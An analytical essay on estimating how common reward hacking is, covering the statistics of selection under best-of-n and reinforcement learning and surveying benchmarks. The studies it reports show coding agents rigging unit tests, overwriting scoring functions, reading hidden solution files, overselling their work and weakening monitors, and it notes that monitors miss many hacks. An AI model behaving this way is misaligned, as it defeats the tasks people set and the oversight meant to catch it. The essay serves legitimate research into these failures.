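# Inferring the base rate of reward hacking from the behaviour of optimized policies

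## Reward hacking, optimizers and what "base rate" can mean

Reward hacking occurs when an optimization process finds behaviour that scores well on the designers' chosen measure of success by a route they did not intend, leaving the task undone. Researchers have described it for years in simulated robots and game-playing programs, and many recent reports concern language models that write code. Most of this work is about detecting or preventing the failure. A narrower, statistical question is how common such behaviour was before the optimization started, and whether anyone can infer this from the optimized system alone.

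The plainest example is a coding experiment, *SimHack*, in which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on 992 programming problems. The prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would check the solution, but did not show its code. A model could therefore write its own run_tests(). Each attempt earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. After training, a model that had rarely rigged its tests could do so in more than half of its attempts.

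Even if a model tampers with its tests almost every time at the end of such a run, test-tampering strategies may be rare among the strategies a coding model could follow. Training favours high scores, and it can produce a strategy that is very rare. If the model had been drawn at random, its tampering would be good evidence that such strategies are common, just as nine red balls in ten draws suggest a mostly red urn. How misleading that inference is for a trained model depends on what the optimizer did and on what "common" means.

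Similar cases have occurred where nobody planted a loophole. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes one in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Given a programming-contest problem, OpenAI's model o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always returned a perfect score.

### Policies, proxies and hackable pairs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The model is the policy, and each response is one draw from it. The true objective is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the number that the optimizer raises. The standard example is passing unit tests as a proxy for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). A hack is a response or a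 policy that scores highly on the proxy by an unintended route, without doing the task.

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their setting a policy π moves through a series of states and collects rewards along the way. Its value J(π) is the total it collects on average, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions give every policy two values, J₁ and J₂. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

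J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score on one reward and lowers it on the other. If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true objective, the switch improves the proxy score but worsens performance on the true objective.

Their example is a cleaning robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The robot has eight possible policies, which make 28 pairs, and this is the only pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Ten such pairs would give the same result, because hackability is a property of the two reward functions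 and involves no count of policies and no probabilities.

Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable in this sense, including those that cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them gives all policies the same value or both put all policies in the same order. They called hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and wrote that a probabilistic version of the definition would seem to require assumptions about how likely an optimizer is to encounter a given policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that we can't tell from a pair's hackability whether the trained policy does good or harm.

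Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a definition that does mention a starting point. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a proxy is a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats this formal statement. The definition classifies a trained policy as a whole, by its average true reward. If a model honestly solved 40% of its problems before training, and afterwards solves 60% honestly and rigs the tests on another 10%, it has not hacked under this definition, because its true reward has gone up.

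Measuring a frequency therefore requires labelling each response, and researchers must choose what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues sorted responses into "hack", "correct" and "other". Their "hack" covers a home-made test that passes wrong code, a rigged test that fails to rescue wrong code, and a rigged test attached to a solution that works. Strictly, only the first of these earns the reward without doing the task. The other two show an attempt to hack, and a researcher who leaves them out will report a lower rate from the same data.

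### Three ways to optimize

Best-of-n is the simplest optimizer. It draws n candidate responses from a base policy, scores each with the proxy, and returns the top scorer, leaving the model unchanged. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used and susceptible to reward hacking. It is susceptible because a single hack among the n candidates is returned whenever no other candidate scores as high.

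Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Deng and colleagues used, the current policy writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each problem in a batch. The algorithm scores each rollout, subtracts the average score for the same problem and divides by the spread. It then adjusts the model's weights to make above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less so. The adjusted policy generates the next batch, which is the main difference from best-of-n. A hack that earned reward at step 10 is more likely to appear at step 11, so a hack rate measured before training applies only to the start of the run.

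A third method adds a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all responses y to a prompt. It takes the responses that the new policy gives and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. The optimizer then maximizes the average proxy reward minus τ times the divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the exact solution, which in this notation is

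π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ),

with r(y) the proxy reward. Every response keeps its base probability times a factor that depends only on its score. A hack and an honest solution with equal scores get equal boosts, and a response that the base policy never gives stays at zero.

The penalty may do little against rare hacks. Suppose that 1 in 50,000 base responses is a hack, and that a trained policy produces only hacks, in the same relative proportions as before. Each hack is then 50,000 times as probable as it was under the base policy, so the divergence is log 50,000, or about 10.8. With τ at 0.1, the penalty is about 1.1 points of reward. Passing a rigged test in the *SimHack* setup gave a reward of 3. On problems that the base policy hardly ever solves, the all-hack policy would therefore still score well above the base policy after the penalty.

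### Four shares under one name

When the onlooker calls test-tampering common, the obvious reply is: common among what? People use "base rate" for at least four different shares.

The broadest sense of "base rate" is the fraction of a whole policy space that hacks, where the space might be every possible setting of a network's weights or every program up to some length. This fraction is undefined without a measure, which is a rule for how much each region of the space counts, and no choice of measure is obviously right.

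The share of the base policy's outputs that are hacks is much easier to measure. For a given model, set of prompts and sampling method, we can draw responses and count the hacks. We call this share p, and the share of hacks in whatever the optimizer returns h. Below, "base rate" means p unless stated otherwise. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) sampled a small model's responses to mathematics problems and looked for 14 known patterns that can trick an AI grader into accepting an empty answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". They found 19 cases in 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,200.

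Another measure is the share of high-scoring attempts that are hacks. Rogero reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming tasks and judged that 63% of the *successful* attempts had retrieved a known solution rather than deriving one. That figure describes a finished model, so it isn't a base rate, but one can compute the same share for a base policy's outputs. The share depends as much on how often the policy succeeds honestly as on how often it hacks. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a test suite that no honest solution can pass. Every passing solution there is a hack, so the share is 100% even if the model produces only one in a billion tries. Counting only high scorers also misses hacks that fail. METR first looked for hacks among unusually high scores, then read every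 run on the affected tasks and found far more, because many attempted hacks had not worked.

The remaining sense counts whole tasks or training runs. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated thousands of small artificial environments, drew true and proxy rewards for them at random, and optimized the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That percentage depends on the environments and rewards they chose. The result from Lyu and colleagues also depends on their setup. Hacks took hold in 12 of their 36 main runs, but they had planted the patterns in the starting policies of 33 of those runs because they expected nothing to happen at the natural rate.

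With invented numbers for a single imaginary coding model, the four shares might look like this:

| Quantity | What one counts | Invented result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy space | Random weight settings that yield a test-tampering model | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00000001% |
| Share of the base policy's outputs (p) | Hacks among a million responses | 20 | 0.002% |
| Share among high scorers | Hacks among the 100 of those responses that pass | 20 | 20% |
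| Share of training runs | Runs, out of ten from this base policy, in which hacks take over | 6 | 60% |

These numbers are consistent with one another. The 0.002% and the 20% describe the same million responses, of which 20 hacks and 80 honest solutions pass. If the model were given easier problems, on which 500,000 honest attempts pass, the share of hacks among high scorers could drop from 20% to 0.004% without any change in p. The 60% results from training, which makes hacks more frequent each time they earn a reward. Someone who guessed that tampering was common could be right about the training runs but overestimate p by a factor of 30,000.

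Published hack rates often measure none of the four. Thaman ran two related models through the same tasks and found exploits in 13.9% of runs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and in 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The 13.9% is an h. The 0.6% is not the matching p, because R1-Zero's reinforcement learning did not start from V3, which was trained separately after the two models' common pretraining.

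### Which decisions need which share

Suppose a laboratory plans a training run of a million rollouts and wants to know whether the run is likely to contain a hack. It needs p, measured on the prompts that the run will use. If N rollouts are independent draws from the base policy, the expected number of hacks is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − exp(−Np) for small p. If p is 1 in 50,000, a million rollouts should contain about 20 hacks and are practically certain to contain at least one. The chance of at least one is 63% if p is one in a million, and 1% if p is one in 100 million. Because the policy changes as it trains, the formula is a guide to whether the untrained policy would produce a first hack, not a forecast of the final count.

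Hacks can appear during training without spreading. Lyu and colleagues use a quantity they call exposure, which is the number of responses per training step multiplied by the rate at which the policy produces a given pattern and the rate at which the grader wrongly accepts it. Their runs used 256 responses per step. At the natural rate of 1 in 9,200, and with a grader that accepted every hack, a run would begin with fewer than 0.03 rewarded hacks per step, about 70 times lower than the exposure of any pattern that was first to take hold in their experiments. One run with no planted patterns produced 5 hacks in 76,800 responses, and they never spread.

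A laboratory choosing between training recipes therefore wants to know what share of runs go wrong under each recipe, and p is only one input to that share. Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hack rate can take longer to reach the point where half its rollouts are hacks. From the same starting policy, they could shift that point by changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts per problem could make it come earlier, and they suggest this is because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and earn its reward.

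Someone deciding whether to trust code that has passed its tests needs to know the share of hacks among high scorers. In the table's example, one in five passing solutions is fake, although the model tampers only once in 50,000 attempts. Hacks are also much easier to find among the passing solutions. A reviewer who reads all 100 of them will see all 20 hacks, but would have only about a 0.2% chance of seeing even one in 100 responses picked at random from the million.

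It is harder to find a practical decision that depends on the share of hacking policies in the whole policy space. That share matters mostly in general arguments about training, such as whether a method that starts from random weights would tend to produce a policy that hacks. A laboratory that starts from a pretrained language model is not drawing weights at random, and even an exact figure for the whole space would barely constrain that model's p.

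## Reported cases and measured hack rates in trained models

People collected reward hacks as curiosities before anyone tried to measure how often they happen. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, creatures selected for speed evolved into tall towers that fell over. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a similar list in 2020, and Rogero retells three of its entries. A boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, a simulated claw fooled a human judge by hovering in front of a ball it had not grasped, and a virtual body used a simulator bug to slide instead of walking.

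Recent cases mostly concern agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June. Misbehaviour overlaps with reward hacking but is a wider category. Rogero recounts that in July OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

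None of these lists has a denominator. The number of entries, K, is roughly

K = N · h · d · q,

where N is the number of runs, h the share of them that hack, d the chance that someone notices a hack and q the chance that whoever notices it publishes it. A reader sees only K. Nineteen cases could come from 20,000 runs or from 200 million, and if use of the agents tripled while h fell by half, the list would still grow faster than before. Lehman's contributors were also choosing stories that had surprised them, so q was highest for the oddest hacks. A list can prove that an exploit exists and that some optimizer found it. To get a frequency, somebody has to count the runs in which nothing happened.

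### Rates from purpose-built tests

Counting hacks requires a rule for recognizing them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that cannot be passed honestly. The tasks come from two existing sets: LiveCodeBench, which consists of short algorithmic problems, and SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software projects. A language model altered the unit tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, and in the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The instructions give the specification priority over the tests, so every pass is a hack.

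GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The wording of the prompt could matter even more than the choice of tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% of the time with the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 end a task by flagging it for a human, its cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

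Most real tasks do have an honest solution, and on those the rates can be far lower. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. Automatic checks and language-model judges flagged suspicious solutions, which a person then reviewed. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hacked once (0.7%), Anthropic's Claude Code three times (2.1%) and Google's Gemini CLI once (0.7%). The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. On those nine, Codex hacked four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

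The measured rate also depended on the definition of a hack. Gabor and colleagues labelled another 30 of Claude Code's answers to the sound problems "heuristic", meaning that the code handles many of the test cases without solving the problem in general. They classed these answers as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them would have raised Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%.

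Thaman tested 13 models, including the two DeepSeek models compared earlier. Each model attempted 40 task instances and 35 longer chains of tasks. The tasks were multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, in a workspace with weaknesses common in public test set-ups. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The 95% confidence interval extended up to 1.3% for the two Claude models and was 10.0% to 18.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tightening the workspace, for example by protecting the grader's files and checking each step, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8% against 83.2%), so most of the hacking was not needed to complete the tasks.

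Another approach is to plant loopholes and detect when a model uses them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, for example by hiding a puzzle's solution in a file system that the model could search. The 12 models they ranked had hack rates between 8.5% and 28.5%, averaged over four types of hack. A single model's hack rate could vary widely depending on the loophole. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted programming errors in 28% of its trials.

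In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. They put a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests into the agent's workspace, and a monitor logged every access to these planted files. The table gives the runs in which the agent accessed them at least once, under three of the five prompts.

| Model | No instruction about hacking | Vague warning not to use loopholes | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
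|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 87 (34.5%) | 14 of 88 (15.9%) | 0 of 88 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 of 89 (44.9%) | 22 of 88 (25.0%) | 4 of 88 (4.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 20 of 88 (22.7%) | 10 of 85 (11.8%) | 0 of 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 88 (30.7%) | 15 of 86 (17.4%) | 0 of 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 of 86 (47.7%) | 52 of 87 (59.8%) | 14 of 86 (16.3%) |

The vague warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini hacked more often with it. The middle column is probably the closest to practice, since a designer who knew about the loophole would close it. The counts are strict because opening a planted file is enough to count as a hack, even in a run where Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. They are also lenient, because an agent that cheated without using the folder counts as honest.

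Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models, all but Gemini, on the two older benchmarks. The models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie, with 100 samples each. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A model such as Claude Opus 5 therefore has no single hack rate, because the rate depends on the tasks, the prompt and the definition of hacking.

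Some published figures that look like hack rates measure something else. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each individual feature, and hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one. With the Claude Code agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points. Every program might have failed a moderate number of hidden tests, so the gap doesn't imply that 43% to 48% of the programs were hacks. One program was a 2,900-line lookup table that had memorized the test inputs, which is clearly a hack. But a genuine attempt whose parts fit together badly also produces a gap, so the gap alone can't distinguish between the two.

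### METR's evaluations and real coding sessions

METR's rates come from tasks it built to measure ability, so nobody planted the loopholes. According to Roth and colleagues, METR's 2025 report found that o3 hacked in 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. METR also tried several wordings of one task's prompt, and Rogero reprints the results. The original wording led to hacking in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and it rose to 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. It was 70% with either a request not to reward hack or an explanation that the code would help researchers working on Alzheimer's disease. I would not conclude from the rise to 95% that polite requests backfire, because it may amount to only three runs. All five percentages are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 runs per prompt.

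The same is true of the contrast with ImpossibleBench, where a prompt reduced GPT-5's hack rate from 92% to 1%. That prompt described the exact situation and gave the model something else to do.

METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, as quoted by Rogero. In a MirrorCode task, according to the research group Epoch AI, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing the source code and match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Current agents can finish some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The 80% figure counts attempts to hack whether or not they worked, and it comes from tasks near the limit of what the model could do.

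METR (2026) found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software, but gave no percentage. How METR scored the cheating greatly changed its estimate of Sol's time horizon, METR's main measure of ability, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when every cheating attempt counted as a failure, above 270 hours when the attempts counted as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when they were discarded. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

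The results above all come from tests. The best count so far for ordinary use is from Transluce, an AI research organization, which examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from its own staff's work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers two behaviours: overselling, where the agent presents its work to the user as better than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where it weakens checks or reviews without permission. A language model judged each transcript against a detailed rubric, and a second model tried to refute every case the first had rated severe. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

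Neither behaviour quite matches the definition of a hack used here. No program awards points in a live session, so the nearest thing to a proxy reward is the user's satisfaction, which overselling raises without the work being done. The 1.9% and 1.8% figures also exclude milder cases. But users brought these tasks for their own reasons, and no researcher picked them for being easy to cheat on, so the figures are a better guide to everyday coding than rates measured on impossible tests. They are unreliable for comparing models because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

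### Do more capable models hack more?

The studies seem to disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among Claude models, where the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. According to Rogero's summary, Cursor's audit also found more hacking in more capable models, except among GPT models. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models, and in EvilGenie the hack rate fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models.

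Much of the disagreement could come from the difficulty of the tasks. Let s be the share of attempts in which the model reaches an honest solution without resorting to a hack, and c the share of the remaining attempts in which it hacks. Then the measured rate is

h = (1 − s) · c.

For example, a weaker model that solves 40% of a test honestly and hacks in 10% of the remaining attempts would have an overall hack rate of 6%. A stronger model that solves 90% honestly and hacks in 30% of the rest would have a rate of 3%. The stronger model is three times as likely to hack when it has no honest solution, yet it hacks half as often overall. On ImpossibleBench, no attempt has an honest solution, so the stronger model would have the higher overall rate.

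There is decent evidence that models hack more when tasks are harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. The median number of tool calls in successful honest solutions rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the last rise is too small to mean much alone. Hacking also increased with difficulty in the command-line tests and in most of the text games. Gabor and colleagues note that their own downward trend might only mean that hacking had moved to tasks harder than the ones in their fixed set.

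Failed honest attempts explain only some of the cheating, though. In the command-line runs with the vague warning, Roth and colleagues found that half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, often too early for much honest work to have failed. In ImpossibleBench, letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks modestly, from 33% to 38%.

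Difficulty also cannot explain the Claude exception on ImpossibleBench, where no version of the task has an honest solution. Something in how Anthropic trained the later models probably lowered c. The SpecBench trend is weak evidence about hacking in either direction. Weaker models write programs that fail when their features have to work together, and this widens the gap even without cheating. The gap also grows with program size, by 27 or 28 points at its upper end for each tenfold increase in lines of code. One would expect ordinary bugs to produce this pattern too.

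### Choosing tasks, models and episodes

Training is one form of selection, and it has already acted on every model discussed so far. Researchers and companies then select again when they decide what to test and what to publish.

A measured hack rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In EvilGenie, Codex hacked 1 of the 145 sound problems and 4 of the nine faulty ones, an overall rate of 3.2%. If half of the problems had been faulty and Codex had hacked each kind at the same rate, the overall rate would have been about 23%. Designers who plant hacks also decide how hard they are to find. In the text games, the hidden answer could be in the starting folder or encrypted several folders away with its key elsewhere, and Roth and colleagues found less hacking when the answer was harder to reach. These benchmarks are built to compare models or test defences, and they can still do that, but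 their percentages can't be read as hack rates for coding tasks in general.

Researchers also choose which models to study. They favour prominent ones with strong results, and sometimes they choose a model because it hacks. When Roth and colleagues studied how hacking develops over a series of games, they used three of their five models because the other two had shown no hacking in that configuration. This was sensible for their purpose, but an average over the three would overstate the hack rate for all five.

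Measured rates also miss hacks that nobody detects. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on transcripts already known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. If half of all runs on complex tasks were hacks, monitors with those detection rates would flag between 21% and 33% of runs, assuming no false alarms. Detection may also get worse as models change. METR wrote that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could increase its concern, since the models might have learned to avoid detection.

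Finally, the reported cases depend on what gets published. METR says its collection of incidents draws on public documents, cases that companies reported to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. A company that monitors its agents closely and shares what it finds will contribute more incidents than one that does neither. Companies may also influence what outsiders publish. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

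Using easily hacked tasks raises the measured rate, and missing hacks lowers it. The preference for reporting striking incidents makes hacking seem more common to news readers. I see no way to work out the net effect from the published numbers, and it presumably differs between sources.

### Why a hundred hacks may be a few observations

Hacks within one long session are not independent of each other, although the formulas for estimating a rate usually assume that attempts are. Roth and colleagues had three models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the answer hidden in a file. Each model played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in the series. A model often played several games before it first opened the file, but after that it almost always did so again.

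They call hacking "addictive", but the result also has a more ordinary explanation. After the first hack, the model has the file's location in its memory, so the second hack takes less searching, and the method has already worked once. Under either explanation, the second hack mostly results from the first, so it adds little evidence about how readily the model starts hacking.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If attempts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two attempts in the same group, then n attempts carry about as much information as

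n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Each model played 200 games of Wordle in groups of ten. With an assumed ρ of 0.8, those 200 games are worth about 24 independent ones. An error margin computed from 200 would then be almost three times too narrow.

The rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a model plays a series of ten games and hacks in games six through ten, the hack rate is 100% per series but 50% per game. Roth and colleagues count series, and Transluce counts whole sessions, so a session with one severe lapse counts as much as a session with twenty. Thaman counts each separately scored step as an observation, so those confidence intervals are too narrow if a model that cheats on one step tends to cheat on the next.

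Whole models are related in a similar way. Two models from one company may share pretraining data and graders, and if both learned a habit from the same flawed grader, that is closer to one event than two.

### Which share do these rates estimate?

Nearly all of these rates are values of h, the share of hacks among an optimizer's outputs. Each describes the outputs of a finished model on one set of tasks. The ImpossibleBench rate is also a value of h, because Zhong and colleagues divide the number of hacks by the number of tasks, not the number of passes.

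These cases and hack rates are not evidence about the share of hacking policies in the space of all policies, because the models are not a random sample from that space.

In Thaman's tests, 11 of 13 models hacked at least once on the standard tasks and all 13 did on the hard ones. These counts don't show how often training goes wrong. The longer the test, the more likely a model is to hack at least once, and a model that hacks in 1% of independent attempts has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300. The 13 models are also well-known products, several of them from the same companies, so they aren't a random sample of training runs. To estimate the share of its own runs that go wrong, a laboratory would have to repeat a training recipe many times and include the runs it abandoned.

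None of the studies measured p, the rate before optimization, by running the pretrained model behind, say, Claude Opus 5 on the same 89 command-line tasks, so the 30.7% in the table can't be compared with a starting rate. The figure can still serve as p for a later run. If a laboratory began a new round of reinforcement learning on Claude Opus 5 using those tasks, with the planted folder in place and no warning in the prompt, about three in ten of the first attempts would open the folder. Whether that share then grew would depend on whether opening the folder raised the score.

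## How selection changes the share of hacks

Inferring the base rate from a finished model's hack rate requires knowing how the optimizer changed the mix of responses. Best-of-n is the easiest optimizer to analyse because a few lines of algebra give its effect exactly.

Suppose that a base policy produces a hack with probability p, that the n candidates are independent draws, and that every hack outscores every honest response. All n candidates are honest with probability (1 − p)^n, and in every other case best-of-n returns a hack. So h is the chance of at least one hack, as in the earlier formula for training rollouts:

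h = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) works through the smallest example, a model with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, which is the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n with p = 1/2.

| Base rate p (h at n = 1) | h at n = 64 | h at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
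| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.47 | practically 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | practically 1 |
| 0.3 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

At n = 64, anyone who knows n can calculate the base rate as p = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/n) and tell 0.001 from 0.01. At n = 10,000, the formula still holds but is nearly useless, because base rates of 0.001 and 0.3 both give a system that practically always hacks. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to wait for an honest response, which appears about once in 22,000 outputs if p is 0.001. Each output requires 10,000 candidates, so this would take about 220 million draws from the base policy. Reading 100 of those draws directly would be enough to distinguish the two rates.

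For small p, h is again close to 1 − exp(−np), so it depends only on the product np. A system that hacks half the time has an np of about 0.69, which fits a base rate of 1 in 144 with n = 100, 1 in 14,400 with n = 10,000, or 1 in 1.4 million with n = 1,000,000. Even a precise measurement of h therefore can't determine p unless the search effort n is also known.

The true search effort is often larger than the n in the sampling code. A developer who draws 64 candidates under each of ten system prompts and keeps the best answer has searched 640 candidates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats changing weights, selecting among outputs and revising prompts as three ways of optimizing against the same flawed score. In one production system, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary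 that tended to win the judge's approval, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change. Someone who sees only the final prompt can't tell how many others the search discarded.

Variation between prompts causes another error, even when n is known. Suppose that hacks make up half of the responses to one prompt in ten and never occur on the other nine. The average p is 0.05. Best-of-64 sampling selects a hack on almost every run of the vulnerable prompts and never on the others, so the overall h is 0.10. Putting 0.10 into the inverse formula gives a p of 0.0016, about 30 times too low. The formula has to be applied to each prompt separately.

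### When honest responses can win

The formula fails if some honest responses outscore the hacks. In general, best-of-n returns a response with a given score when all n candidates score that much or less, but not all of them score less. If F is the share of base outputs that score no higher, and G the share that score strictly lower, the probability is

F^n − G^n.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for responses with distinct scores, and the same reasoning covers a group of responses that share a score.

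Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are hacks that score 0.8, 1% are honest solutions that score 1.0, and the remaining 69% are honest failures with low scores. Best-of-n then returns a hack with probability 0.99^n − 0.69^n, which is 30% at n = 1, 88% at n = 10, 37% at n = 100 and 0.004% at n = 1,000.

An auditor who tested only the best-of-1,000 system would see about one hack in 23,000 outputs, although nearly a third of the candidates are hacks. Failing to find hacks in an optimized system therefore does not show that they are rare in the base policy. An operator who cut n from 1,000 to 10 to save money would turn an almost hack-free system into one that hacks in most of its answers.

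Ties are common when the reward is pass or fail, because a rigged test and a correct solution earn the same score. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, the winner is a random pick from the passing candidates. In the invented model from earlier, a fifth of the passing responses are hacks. A larger n makes it more likely that at least one candidate passes, but h levels off at 20%.

In Wahi's exact example with five possible outputs, the effect of selection depends heavily on which output the proxy overrates. One version of the proxy gives its top score to a poor output that the base policy produces 0.5% of the time. Calculated from Wahi's listed probabilities and scores, average true reward under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as the rare output is selected more often. Another version gives the top score to a worthless output that makes up half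 of the base policy's responses. In that version, average true reward falls from the start, reaching 0.18 at n = 2. In both versions, best-of-n eventually selects the overrated output nearly every time, although the base policy produces one 100 times as often as the other.

### Limits that need no knowledge of the scores

Some conclusions about p hold whatever the scores are. If best-of-n returns a hack, at least one candidate was a hack, so h can't exceed 1 − (1 − p)^n. If all n candidates are hacks, best-of-n has to return one, so h can't be less than p^n. Solving both inequalities for p gives

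1 − (1 − h)^(1/n) ≤ p ≤ h^(1/n).

| Observed h | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.63 | 0.0001 to 0.955 | 0.000001 to 0.9995 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 to 0.990 | 0.023 to 0.999 | 0.0002 to 0.99999 |

With h = 0.9 and n = 100, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.023 to 0.999. The low end applies if hacks always outscore honest responses. The high end applies if honest responses always win, so that the system returns a hack only when all 100 responses in the batch are hacks. Both limits are attainable, so the range can't be narrowed using h and n alone. The limits also hold for averages over prompts, unlike the exact formula.

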